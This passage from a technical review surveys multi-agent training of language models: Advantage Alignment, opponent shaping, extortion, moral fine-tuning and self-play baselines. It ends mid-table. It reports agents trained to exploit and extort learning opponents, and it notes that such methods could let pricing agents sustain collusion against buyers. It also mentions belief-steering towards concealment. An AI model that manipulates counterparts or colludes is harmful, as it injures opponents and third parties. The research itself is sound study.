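When ordinary GRPO trained a learner against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the learner came to cooperate. It could not earn more than the agent, and it did best by cooperating. This is strong evidence that the agent's cooperation depends on how its partner behaves, because training would have rewarded the learner for exploiting an agent that cooperated regardless. The result also shows that ordinary GRPO learns a good response to the player it faces, rather than being biased towards greed. In self-play, that player is usually becoming greedy too.

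### Failed runs

In each of the splitting games, two of the eight training runs turned greedy, and one run in the Prisoner's Dilemma was unstable. Averaging across runs obscures these differences. In Trust-and-Split, six runs at 50 points and two at 27.5 would average about 44, a score none of them had.

Piche and colleagues trace the poor runs to a technical fault. One program generates the agents' replies and another updates the model's weights, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text. To correct for this, the training program scales each update by the ratio of the two probabilities, capped at 2. In the failed runs, the mismatch grew until the updates became unreliable. The agents' language then drifted, and they stopped following the required format. The program had to request new replies repeatedly, which left time for fewer updates.

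All three Advantage Alignment runs with Olmo 3, another open model, diverged after about 400 steps. Ordinary training made models greedy in every family tested, but Advantage Alignment has been less consistent across models. Its failures look more like unstable training than a flaw in the idea of reciprocity, but they would still affect anyone using the method.

### Regularisation in the three games

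The full training objective also contains an entropy bonus and a KL penalty, but no game uses both. The Prisoner's Dilemma uses only the entropy bonus, with a weight of 0.01, and the splitting games use only the KL penalty, with a weight of 0.001.

The penalty is too weak to keep a model cooperative. At this weight, a shift from 90% to 10% cooperation incurs a penalty of less than 0.002. Piche and colleagues divide the points in Trust-and-Split by 100 before training, so a player that asks for all the coins with a losing hand gains 0.05 against a cooperator, over 25 times the penalty. A much stronger penalty might have slowed the shift towards greedy play, but without runs at other weights there is no way to tell how much either form of regularisation contributed.

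### What the method needs to know

To calculate A²ₜ, the training program needs the other player's rewards. These are easy to get in self-play, where one program runs both sides. The trained agent doesn't need them when it plays. In Trust-and-Split, for example, the agent sees only its own hand and the messages until the round is over.

Advantage Alignment uses both players' rewards, which complicates the comparison with ordinary GRPO, which uses only a player's own. Duque and colleagues made the values in their negotiation game public so that Advantage Alignment would not have an unfair edge. Training on summed payoffs is a fairer comparison because it also uses both players' rewards. It produced agents that greedy players could exploit, so knowing the other player's rewards is not enough to explain Advantage Alignment's result.

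Piche and colleagues tested only two-player games. The formula extends to more players by adding a term for each other player. Duque and colleagues used it to train small networks in a game where seven players harvest apples that grow back only if enough are left. Their best agent outscored all the methods they compared it with, but they had picked it from ten training runs.

The games also leave out anyone who might lose from the players' cooperation. In a market, the same update would teach a seller to answer a rival's high price with a high price and a price cut with a price cut. Such sellers could sustain collusion more firmly than those in Fish and colleagues' study, which followed each other's price cuts only weakly. The method needs both sides' rewards, which competing companies would not normally share, but each company could get them by training its agent in self-play on a simulated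 market.

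## Training that influences or infers the other player's strategy

Advantage Alignment represents the other player's response with a formula. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) uses a method called ShapeLLM, which instead lets the other player learn and rewards an agent for the results of that learning.

### Training across another agent's learning

The experiments pair two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a very small open model from 2024. One is an ordinary learner, whose prompt contains the payoffs and the previous round's moves. It updates its weights after every 20-round game to earn more points. The other copy, the shaper, plays five games before it updates its weights, and its training reward is its total over all 100 rounds. Giving up points in the first game can therefore increase the shaper's total if it changes what the opponent does in the fifth.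 Both copies learn with Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far one update can move the policy.

The shaper needs a record of how its opponent is changing. An earlier method used a recurrent network, whose memory carried over from one game to the next. Language models have no such memory, so ShapeLLM writes the record into the prompt as a running count of each joint action since the first of the five games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the count might read "CC: 1, CD: 1, DC: 2, DD: 3", where C is cooperation and D is defection. The prompt also gives the latest joint action. The count stays short however many rounds have passed, but it omits the order of the rounds, so 20 rounds of mutual cooperation look the same whether they happened early or late.

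### What the shaper and its opponent earn

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here, each player gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. The table shows average points per round after training and includes two ordinary learners for comparison. In the last row, the shaper received 6 points instead of 3 for mutual cooperation during training. The pair's total excludes this bonus.

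| Game | Each of two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent | Pair's total without shaper | Pair's total with shaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.00 | 3.96 | 0.10 | 2.00 | 4.06 |
| Matching Pennies | about 0 | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Chicken | 2.00 | 2.98 | 1.01 | 4.00 | 3.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 | 3.96 | 3.96 | 2.60 | 7.92 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with bonus | 1.00 | 5.88 | 2.86 | 2.00 | about 5.9 |

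In the first three games, the shaper gained at its opponent's expense, but the pair's total payoff did not fall noticeably in any of them. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the total doubled, because the players earn 4 points together when only one defects and 2 when both do. Exploitation lowers welfare there only compared with mutual cooperation, which would earn them 6.

The shaper's own payoffs determine which way it steers its opponent. In the Stag Hunt, its best outcome is for both players to hunt the stag, which is also best for the opponent. Two ordinary learners ended up hunting hares in 90% of runs, and the shaper prevented this. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the shaper does best by defecting against a cooperator. The bonus made mutual cooperation worth more to the shaper than defecting, and it taught the opponent to cooperate. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026)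 describes a method that steers an opponent's beliefs, and the reward also determines whether that method promotes cooperation, concealment or confusion.

Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' points did not work. The shaper cooperated while its opponent defected, because punishing a defection lowers the sum. With the bonus, punishing a defection raises the shaper's score from 0 to 1, which gives it an incentive to insist on cooperation.

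### How durable the exploitation is

In Chicken, the shaper stopped swerving early in training and the opponent learned to swerve. This is an equilibrium, because an opponent that also stayed on course would lose 5 points.

The result in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not an equilibrium, because the opponent earned 0.10 points a round and could have earned at least 1 by always defecting. During training, the shaper first cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally lowered it slowly to almost nothing. By then the opponent had probably almost stopped trying defection, so it could not learn that defection earned more points. Another test supports this explanation. When a change of prompt made both players start by cooperating 99% of the time, some runs stayed at that rate until Garcia Segura and colleagues added an entropy bonus. An opponent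 with a lasting entropy bonus might have escaped exploitation by the shaper, but they did not test one.

A control experiment tested whether the shaper's extra information was enough to explain its success. One of two ordinary learners was given a running count of the joint actions, reset at the start of each game. The count made no difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma or Matching Pennies. In Chicken, the informed learner earned 2.60 and the other 1.38, but when the other learner's actions had different labels, the informed learner earned 1.00 and the other 3.00. The outcome in Chicken therefore depended on the models' initial habits rather than on the count.

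This rules out a count within one game as the explanation, but it does not show which of the shaper's other advantages mattered. The shaper remembered earlier games, was trained on a total over a longer period and updated less often. Garcia Segura and colleagues also tuned its learning rate and other settings for each game, while mostly using one set of settings for the ordinary learners.

The exploitation still worked against different opponents. Changing the letters for the two actions from N and Y to I and X lowered an untrained opponent's first-round cooperation from 68% to 12%, but the shaper earned over 3.9 points with either pair of letters. It did somewhat worse when the prompt showed the payoffs as a table, earning 3.50 points while its opponent earned 0.53.

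### Extortion

ShapeLLM influences an opponent whose weights change between games. A model with fixed weights can still adapt within a game, and another player may be able to exploit that adaptation too. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues argue that this vulnerability can lead to cooperation when both players have it.

Their argument depends on extortion, a kind of strategy that William Press and Freeman Dyson described in 2012. An extorter makes cooperation the other player's best reply but keeps most of the gain. With the payoffs above, one such rule cooperates with these probabilities:

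- 80% after both cooperated;
- 50% after only the extorter defected;
- 30% after only the other player defected;
- 0% after both defected.

Against this rule, a player that always defects ends up with 1 point a round. A player that always cooperates averages 2.14, the most anyone can get against the extorter, while the extorter averages 3.29. The extorter's gain over mutual defection is exactly twice the other player's.

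Two players that follow this rule rigidly do badly, because eventually both defect in the same round and neither cooperates again. Mutual extortion can produce cooperation only if the players also adapt to each other.

### From varied opponents to cooperation

Weis and colleagues used small recurrent networks with 128 memory units, not language models, and trained them only on the Prisoner's Dilemma. In their version, each player gets 1 point if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other player gets −1. Each game lasts 100 rounds.

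They tested each step of their argument in turn. To see whether an agent learns to adapt by playing varied opponents, they trained one against simple strategies whose probabilities of cooperating, in the first round and after each possible outcome, were set at random. The agent wasn't told which strategy it faced, but it learned to infer this from the moves and switch to the best reply during the game.

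They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one, exploiting its tendency to adapt and pushing it to cooperate on unfair terms. The extorter earned about 0.9 points a round, slightly less than the 1 point from full mutual cooperation. With a different training algorithm, it earned about 1.25.

For the last link, two extorters trained against each other. Each pressured the other into cooperating more during a game, and the weight updates then strengthened this cooperation from game to game. This link is the weakest because, with the second algorithm, some pairs later fell back into mutual defection.

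In the full experiment, a learner played half its games against another learner and half against the random strategies. This mixed pool led to cooperation under both algorithms, whereas training only against another learner led to defection. But the learners also ended in mutual defection when the random strategies stayed in the pool and each learner knew from the start whom it was facing. Cooperation therefore required both varied opponents and the need to infer their strategies. An agent that can recognise another learner at once has no need to adapt to it during the game and can simply defect.

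Weis and colleagues expect the result to carry over to large models, which already adapt to their prompts. That is plausible, but language models also have tendencies learned from human text, and they may identify an opponent from its wording or from a name in the prompt. Researchers could test this directly by training a language model against random strategies, with and without a label for each opponent.

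### Moral rewards

Training can also change what counts as a good result for the agent. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on the same Prisoner's Dilemma that Garcia Segura and colleagues used, with four rewards:

- **Selfish:** the model's own points.
- **Deontological:** a penalty of 3 for defecting just after the other player cooperated, and otherwise 0.
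- **Utilitarian:** both players' points added together.
- **Mixed:** the model's own points minus the deontological penalty.

In training against tit-for-tat, the selfish model learned to defect, the utilitarian model learned to cooperate, and the deontological model almost never defected after the other player cooperated. The mixed model also followed this last norm, but cooperated about half the time. Tennant and colleagues trained some models on the selfish reward for 500 episodes and then on a moral reward for 500 more. In later tests, these models played much like those trained only on a moral reward.

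The selfish result is odd, because always cooperating with a tit-for-tat player earns 3 points a round, while always defecting soon earns only 1. The training software probably caused it. Garcia Segura and colleagues used the same library and had to write their own version of PPO, because the standard version treats each response as a separate task. Training that way does not reward a move for its effect on the next round.

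The same flaw would explain why the utilitarian model cooperated whatever its opponent had just done. In a single round, cooperating adds 2 points to the pair's total whether the other player cooperates or defects.

Tennant and colleagues then tried the models on four other games. In one of them, both players get 4 points if both choose the action that stands for defection, and 1 if both choose the other. The utilitarian model still chose "cooperation", which gave the pair less. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of the two action names from training, each model kept choosing its usual name, so the selfish model looked moral and the moral models looked selfish. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the test games are too similar to the training game to prove that the moral principle generalises, but the result with swapped names is a stronger reason for doubt.

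### Selfish and Kantian preferences

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, used worked examples instead of rewards. They fine-tuned two copies of GPT-4o on 400 examples each, in which a calculation leads to the best strategy under the formula

U(x) = (1 − κ) π(x, y) + κ π(x, x).

Here π(x, y) is the agent's expected payoff if it plays strategy x and the other player plays y, the strategy people typically play. The second term is the agent's payoff if both play x, which represents Kant's question of what would happen if everyone acted this way. The selfish agent has κ = 0 and the moral agent has κ = 0.5.

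The training game was a Prisoner's Dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees the move before replying. Suppose mutual cooperation gives 75 points each and mutual defection 30, while a lone defector gets 90 and the other player 10. With κ = 0.5, cooperating unless the other player has already defected scores 55.8, compared with 52.4 for unconditional cooperation and 36.6 for constant defection. If both players follow the conditional rule, neither ever defects, so the Kantian term is the same with or without retaliation. Retaliating raises the selfish term, so this kind of morality is conditional by design.

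The table shows how often each player cooperated, averaged over six sets of payoffs. The figures for people come from an earlier experiment with 112 participants.

| Player | Moving first | After the other cooperated | After the other defected |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 31% | 6% |
| GPT-4o without fine-tuning | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| Selfish GPT-4o | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Moral GPT-4o | 98% | 89% | 6% |

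The moral agent behaved almost like ordinary GPT-4o, so most of the visible change was in the selfish agent. That agent stopped cooperating as second mover but always cooperated as first mover, even though defection was more profitable given its stated beliefs about the other player. Lu and colleagues suspect their choice of training examples caused this.

The agents also set prices in the market from Fish and colleagues' study, where the Nash price is 1.47. With the prompt that stresses long-run profit, two ordinary GPT-4o sellers charged 1.84 on average, two selfish ones 1.73 and two moral ones 1.64. With the prompt that encourages undercutting, the moral sellers charged 1.44, slightly below the Nash price. Each condition had only three runs.

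Lu and colleagues' formula for Kantian preferences implies higher prices, although they consider the low prices consistent with such preferences. Under the formula, a seller counts only its own payoff and considers what would happen if both sellers charged the same price, so it should prefer a price closer to the monopoly level of 1.93. The fine-tuning helped buyers here, but apparently not because the agents applied the moral rule from their training.

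### Goodwill and exploitation

A common objection to moral training is that a selfish opponent can exploit it. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) cites earlier studies in which ethical constraints encouraged cooperation but could also make models easier to exploit. The objection clearly holds for unconditional cooperation. For example, the shaper trained on summed points cooperated while its opponent defected and collected all the points.

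A conditional norm offers more protection. If an agent copies its opponent's last move, an opponent that alternates between cooperation and defection earns 4 and 0 in turn, an average of 2, whereas steady cooperation would earn it 3. Tennant and colleagues' deontological model mostly defected after a defection in tests. But its reward was zero for either reply to a defection, so training did not ensure that it would defend itself.

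Lu and colleagues ran a mild test by pairing a moral seller with a selfish one in their market. With the profit-focused prompt, the moral seller kept its price steady at about 1.68 and the selfish one charged 1.66. At those average prices, the selfish seller earns about 7% more than the moral one, but the moral seller still earns about as much as it would against another moral seller.

Neither study of moral fine-tuning trained an opponent to exploit the finished model. Tennant and colleagues tested their model against an opponent that moved at random, so their results don't show whether a strategic opponent could exploit it. The Advantage Alignment agents of Piche and colleagues have held up against an opponent trained to exploit them.

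## Self-play training with a separate advantage baseline for each role

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players face the same choices and payoffs, so one average return can serve as the advantage baseline for both. Many other games favour one role. The first player in tic-tac-toe gets an extra move, and the second player in Kuhn Poker sees whether the first has bet before deciding. When one model plays both roles in self-play with a shared baseline, its advantage estimates partly reflect which role it had, not just how well it played.

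### Why a shared average adds noise

Suppose a win is worth 1 point and a loss 0, and the first mover wins 60% of games whatever either player does. The first mover then averages 0.6 points and the second mover 0.4, so the average across both roles is 0.5.

| Seat | Shared average: win / loss | Mean advantage | Own average: win / loss | Mean advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First mover | +0.5 / −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.4 / −0.6 | 0 |
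| Second mover | +0.5 / −0.5 | −0.1 | +0.6 / −0.4 | 0 |

With the shared average as the baseline, the first mover's actions get an advantage of +0.1 on average, even though none of them made any difference. If the model happens to choose action A seven times and action B three times in a batch, training tends to make A more likely. A batch with more B choices tends to have the opposite effect. These effects cancel over many batches, so the shared average makes the updates noisier without changing their average direction.

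The amount of noise depends on how unequal the seats are. Giving each seat its own average lowers the average squared advantage, a rough measure of the noise, only from 0.25 to 0.24. If the first mover won 90% of games, the same change would lower it from 0.25 to 0.09.

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *GameSmith* that the return averaged over both seats is therefore always zero, so subtracting a shared average changes nothing. Mixing the seats can also cancel the training signal, which is worse than adding noise to it. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, consider a program that scores the same reply once in each seat and puts both rewards in one GRPO group. The reply earns r in one seat and −r in the other, so the two advantages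 cancel and the model learns nothing about strategy. The advantages don't cancel this way if the model writes each reply for only one seat.

### SPIRAL and the collapse of reasoning

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models in self-play on three zero-sum games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker and a simple trading game. The prompt specifies which player the model is. The only reward comes at the end of the game: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw.

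Their method, role-conditioned advantage estimation, keeps a running average for each seat in each game:

new average = 0.95 × old average + 0.05 × return

advantage = return − new average.

If the first player's average is 0.2, a win raises it to 0.24 and gives all their moves an advantage of 0.76. A loss lowers it to 0.14 and gives the moves an advantage of −1.14. Unlike the shared-seed average of Piche and colleagues, this method doesn't need groups of games with the same seed.

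Without the separate averages, the model stopped reasoning, which Liu and colleagues call "thinking collapse". Its replies shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, often just a bare move such as "bet". Its score on general reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%, and its mathematics score fell from 35% to 12% around step 150 of 400. The updates varied wildly in size, then shrank to almost nothing. With the separate averages, replies stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the general reasoning score rose from 40% to 47%.

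Liu and colleagues blame the noisy updates. The reward doesn't directly penalize a model for dropping its reasoning, because answering only "bet" can still win a hand of poker. But the arithmetic above suggests that separate averages remove much noise only if the seats are very unequal, so other training settings probably contributed. For example, there was no KL penalty to keep the model close to its original way of writing.

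Self-play can also collapse for unrelated reasons. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) studied models that set problems for themselves and solve them. Training stayed stable with every reward tested when a strict filter decided which problems to admit, but none of the rewards kept it stable without the filter.

### Do the games improve reasoning elsewhere?

The table gives average scores on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning. The comparison model in the middle column learned by imitating 25,000 winning games played by Qwen3-32B, a larger model.

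| Model | Before training | Imitating winning games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The gains of "up to 10%" that Liu and colleagues report are percentage points, and the large ones all come from base models, which have not learned to follow instructions. Some of the improvement may therefore just be better instruction-following. Across six games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, Qwen3-4B-Base won 18.7% of the time before self-play and 59.5% after, but an ordinary instruction-tuned model won 57.6% without any training on the games.

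Self-play improved reasoning scores more than training against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, even though the model trained against Gemini went from winning no games to winning 62.5%. Liu and colleagues contrast this rise in win rate with self-play, where the model kept winning 50% to 52% of games against its own recent versions. This is weak evidence of continued learning, since a model that had stopped improving would also win about half.

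Later studies found smaller benefits. In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) reran the official SPIRAL code, and the trained model scored 45% on the AMC-23 mathematics test, against 50% for the untrained model. The test has 40 questions, so the difference is only two questions. A model trained with their own method, which gives moves less credit when GPT-4 judges the reasoning behind them too specific to the game, scored 60%.

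Li and colleagues provide a more useful comparison. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on games that Qwen3-32B had played against itself, and its average on 13 tests rose from 45.5 to 62.5. Fine-tuning it instead on the same amount of Qwen3-32B's reasoning about problems other than games raised the average to 60.8. Most of the gain therefore came from imitating a stronger model's reasoning, and using games added only 1.7 points.

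### MARSHAL: rewards over several turns

SPIRAL gives every move in a game the same credit. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives each turn its own advantage, based on the rewards from that turn onwards. Yuan, Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn Poker and Mini Hanabi, a small version of the cooperative card game in which both players get a point for each correctly played card.

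An existing form of GRPO normalises each turn's reward before adding up the results, so a move can get a lower advantage merely because its game lasted longer. For example, if one game has rewards 0 and 1 and another has rewards 0, 0, 0 and 1, both earn one point in total, and the average reward per turn across both games is 2/6, or 1/3. Subtracting this average from every turn's reward and then adding gives the opening move an advantage of 1 − 2/3 = +1/3 in the short game and 1 − 4/3 = −1/3 in the long game.

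Yuan and colleagues instead add up the remaining rewards first, which gives 1 at every turn of both games, and then subtract the average, which leaves an advantage of zero everywhere. They do this separately for each role. The method still distorts advantages in games that give rewards before the final turn. If a game gives one point in each of two turns, the remaining rewards are 2 and 1, so the second turn gets a lower advantage for an equally good move.

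The next table shows what happened when they removed either part. Scores run from 0 (the worst result observed) to 100 (the theoretical optimum). For the competitive games, I average the scores over both seats.

| Trained on | Tested on | Full method | Without turn-level credit | Without separate roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Tic-tac-toe | 53.7 | 49.4 | 57.0 |
| Tic-tac-toe | Connect Four | 22.8 | 19.5 | 18.0 |
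| Kuhn Poker | Kuhn Poker | 50.8 | 56.8 | 47.5 |
| Kuhn Poker | Leduc Hold'em | 63.0 | 31.7 | 28.6 |
| Mini Hanabi | Mini Hanabi | 55.6 | 53.2 | 52.5 |
| Mini Hanabi | Simple Hanabi | 33.9 | 30.7 | 32.1 |

The full method did best on all three of the harder games that the models had not trained on, and its lead was by far the largest in Leduc Hold'em, a bigger poker game. On the training games, removing one component of the method sometimes improved results. Using separate baselines for each role made little difference in Hanabi, where both players share the reward and so have similar returns. SPIRAL's model collapsed without separate baselines, but none of the models here did, perhaps because their training included a KL penalty.

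A model trained on all three games gained 28.7 points over the original Qwen3-4B in Leduc Hold'em and 22.9 in Simple Hanabi. Training against fixed expert opponents generalised badly here too. The model trained this way on Kuhn Poker scored zero in every other game.

### Many games and stalled training

A separate average for each seat needs enough games to be accurate. Li and colleagues had a language model write new zero-sum games, but most of the 336 resulting variants came up only a few times in training. Their method therefore combines the average of the other games in the batch that have the same rules and seat with a prediction from the game's features, such as its board size. With five games per variant, the two estimates count equally, so if the other four games average 0.5 and the prediction is 0.1, the advantage baseline is 0.3. Self-play with this method raised the average score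 on the 13 reasoning tests from 62.5 to 64.9 and did better than self-play with SPIRAL's running averages.

Learning also stops when every game ends the same way. If the first player always wins, its average return is 1 and every advantage is zero, even if both sides play badly. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Impasse*, observed this in games of open conversation. They keep a fast and a slow running average for each role. If the two agree and almost all games have the same outcome, the program treats training as stalled. It then changes the advantage baseline to the highest past value of the fast average for games with a common outcome, and to the lowest for games with a rare one.

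Suppose almost every game is a draw, and the fast average has ranged from −0.4 to 0.3. A draw has an advantage of about −0.3 instead of 0, a rare win about 1.4 instead of 1, and a rare loss about −0.6 instead of −1. Training therefore moves away from draws and towards rarer outcomes.

This advantage baseline depends on how the game ended, so it changes the direction of training as well as the noise. It can also push a model away from correct play. For example, two perfect players always draw at tic-tac-toe, and the method treats that draw the same as one between two poor players.

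The table gives win rates for Qwen3-4B-Base after training, averaged over games against GPT-5.1 and two small Gemini models.

| Game | SPIRAL | MARSHAL | GRPO with separate roles | Dual-scale method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't Say It (trick the other player into saying a secret word) | 45.9% | 40.9% | 42.0% | 56.7% |
| Negotiation (trade five resources) | 16.8% | 20.7% | 19.2% | 32.4% |
| Two Dollar (split a sum of money) | 27.7% | 27.7% | 27.9% | 34.1% |

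In Negotiation, Wang and colleagues used the best saved version of each competing model but the final version of their own, so the comparison did not favour their method. Its advantage shrank when they randomised the resources' values and shortened the game, with their method reaching 15.4% and GRPO 14.5%.

### Games with room for cooperation

In a zero-sum game, social welfare is the same whatever the players do, so success there cannot show that a model will find or protect joint gains. The scoring can even discourage them, as in Negotiation, where the player whose goods end up worth more wins. If two players start level and a trade would gain one 8 points and the other 10, the player who would gain 8 does better to refuse, because the trade would turn a draw into a loss.

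Separate averages do not solve this problem. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both roles have the same expected return under the same policy, so the two averages would be about equal. The agents would still have the same incentive to defect and would still develop the greedy behavior that Piche and colleagues observed.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether competitive training carries over to cooperation in Hanabi. The scores are percentages of the maximum.

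| Training | Mini Hanabi | Simple Hanabi |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 | 13.9 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 50.5 | 29.8 |
| Kuhn Poker | 45.0 | 29.4 |
| Tic-tac-toe and Kuhn Poker | 24.5 | 11.5 |
| All three games | 54.3 | 36.8 |
| All three games, with SPIRAL's averages | 24.9 | 5.5 |

They conclude from the fourth row that models need cooperative games to learn cooperative skills. But training on either competitive game alone raised both scores considerably, and it is unclear why training on the two together lowered them. Some of the variation may come from reply length rather than cooperative skill. Even the model trained on tic-tac-toe lost 9.6% of its Mini Hanabi games because its replies were too long, and this rose to 20.4% when training did not penalise length.

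Hanabi also has no conflict of interest, since both players receive the same reward. Conversations between people with different goals are closer to a social dilemma. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had one model play every participant in such conversations and in Werewolf, a game in which a few hidden werewolves try to outlast the villagers.

GRPO compares independent answers to the same prompt, but participants in one conversation have different prompts and influence one another. Jiang and colleagues therefore use PPO with a learned estimate of the expected result. This estimate depends on the participant's role, so it can replace a separate average for each role. The method calculates an advantage for each turn, then uses it as the reward for the words in that turn.

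In Werewolf, the trained model raised the werewolves' win rate from about 55% to 72%. One team always wins, however badly everyone plays, so training also rewarded replies that repeated the instructions or mixed languages. To limit this, Jiang and colleagues started from human games, had GPT-5 reject poor turns and stopped training early. Training easily failed without these measures.

In the conversations, GPT-5 scored each participant on criteria such as reaching its goal and maintaining the relationship, so both could score well. In one example, a seller wanted $2.00 a pound for apples and the buyer wanted to pay $1.50. The trained model offered $1.80 with delivery if the buyer ordered in bulk. It scored higher than the original model on seeking compromise and mutual benefit, although neither was a training criterion. However, a GPT-5 model also judged the final test. The comparison also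 covers only the trained participant's behaviour, so it does not show that the participant's partners were better off.

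## Regularisation as a way to choose among equilibria

Separate averages make self-play training less noisy, but they do not determine which equilibrium it reaches when a game has several. *DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses regularisation to do that. The usual purpose of an entropy bonus is to keep a model exploring, but a strong enough bonus also leaves the players with only one equilibrium for training to settle on.

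### Several conventions and no rule for choosing one

Xie and colleagues study teams of language models that work together on a task. One agent may follow a convention of dividing the problem into parts, while another follows one in which everyone proposes a full solution and the team then debates them. Either convention works if the whole team follows it, but a mixture does not. Teams often fail to beat a single model that generates several answers and picks one (best-of-N sampling). Xie and colleagues blame this largely on designs that specify what the agents share but not which convention they should follow.

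They describe such a team as a Markov game with private information. All agents see a public record, such as a shared chat, and each agent also keeps a private history of its own observations, actions and rewards. The agents' joint action determines the next entry in the public record.

Suppose the game has two equilibria whose social welfare differs by Δ. If the agents land on the worse one with probability at least p in every training iteration from k₀ onwards, the expected welfare lost by iteration T is at least

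pΔ(T − k₀ + 1).

With Δ = 2, p = 25% and k₀ = 1, the team loses at least 50 points over 100 iterations. Xie and colleagues call this loss Bayesian regret. It compares the whole team's welfare with that of a chosen joint policy, which individual regret does not do.

The result follows almost directly from the assumption that the mistake persists. It quantifies the loss from unstable selection, but not how often the problem occurs in language models. Xie and colleagues prove a similar result for debates, where agents may keep randomising because others can prepare objections to a predictable proposal. If every action, even a bad one, keeps some minimum probability, the loss per iteration never disappears.

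### The quantal response equilibrium

In a quantal response equilibrium, where better actions are more likely but never certain, a player chooses action a with probability

π(a) = exp(Q(a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(b)/α),

where the sum runs over all the player's actions. Q(a) is the expected payoff of action a given how the others play, and α is the temperature. If one of two actions is worth a point more than the other, a player chooses it 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and over 99.9% of the time at 0.1. Play is in equilibrium when every player follows this formula and the expected payoffs in it match how the others actually play.

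In a single round, the formula gives the policy that maximises expected payoff plus α times entropy, so training with an entropy bonus pushes players towards this kind of equilibrium. Xie and colleagues let the temperature differ between agents and situations. They prove that at least one equilibrium exists for any positive temperatures, and that any limit of these equilibria as the temperatures fall to zero is a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

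### Two matching games

Two simple games show what this does to welfare. In the first, two players choose L or R without talking, and each earns 1 point if they match and nothing otherwise. If the other player chooses L with probability x, then L is worth x and R is worth 1 − x. When both choose L with the same probability, a quantal response equilibrium must satisfy

x = 1 / (1 + exp(−(2x − 1)/α)).

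A coin toss, x = 1/2, is always a solution. At a temperature of 0.25 there are two others, in which both players choose L about 98% or 2% of the time. These move closer together as the temperature rises, and at 0.5 or above only the coin toss remains. The entropy bonus then makes the equilibrium unique, but the players match only by chance, half the time, and earn an average of 1 point between them instead of 2.

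In the second game, each player gets 2 points if both choose L and 1 point if both choose R. The equation becomes

x = 1 / (1 + exp(−(3x − 1)/α)).

At a temperature of 1, its only solution is x ≈ 0.80, and each player earns 2x² + (1 − x)² ≈ 1.33 out of a possible 2. Players who start on the worse convention also end up there. If both keep recalculating their probabilities, their share of L rises from 0 to 27%, then 45%, 59% and 68%, and approaches 80%. Regularisation therefore selects the better convention here, but the players earn a third less than they would by always following it.

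Regularisation can favour the worse equilibrium. In a single-round version of VS-Bench's Monster Hunt, players earn 5 points each for facing the monster together, −2 for facing it alone and 2 for eating an apple. At a temperature of 2, the only equilibrium has each player face the monster about 24% of the time and earn about 1.45 points, less than the 2 points each would earn if both always ate apples. Strong regularisation favours the apple because, against a partner who chooses at random, it earns 2 points while facing the monster earns 1.5 on average.

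### How much randomness the guarantees require

Xie and colleagues give two conditions that guarantee a single equilibrium. The first uses a constant C, which limits how much a player's expected payoffs can change when the players' policies change. With N players, the equilibrium is unique if every temperature is above NC/2. Simultaneous updates then bring any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed factor each time, which is called a contraction. Xie and colleagues give the bound

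C ≤ (2 − γ)R/(1 − γ)²,

where R is the largest possible payoff in a round. The second matching game has a single round, so γ = 0, and R = 2, so this bound guarantees uniqueness only above a temperature of 4. At that temperature, play is close to random.

The bound requires a much higher temperature in long games. With two players, payoffs between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, the required temperature is 10,100, while a player's total discounted payoff cannot exceed 100. At that temperature, the best action is at most 1% more likely than the worst.

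The second, sharper condition requires the lowest temperature to exceed a coupling constant, L_c, which measures how strongly changes in the players' policies reinforce one another. In the first matching game, suppose one player raises its probability of L by a and the other by b. The first player's expected payoff rises by b for L and falls by b for R. Multiplying each payoff change by the change in that action's probability, a for L and −a for R, and adding the results gives 2ab. The second player's term is also 2ab, so the total is 4ab. L_c is the largest possible ratio of this total to 4(a² + b²), the squared size of the two policy changes. The ratio is largest when a = b, so L_c = 1/2, which is exactly the temperature at which the other equilibria disappear.

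The same calculation gives L_c = 3/4 for the second game. The condition is stricter than necessary there, because the equilibrium is already unique above about 0.32. The table shows how each temperature would affect the players.

| Temperature in the second game | Share of L | Points per player |
|---|---|---|
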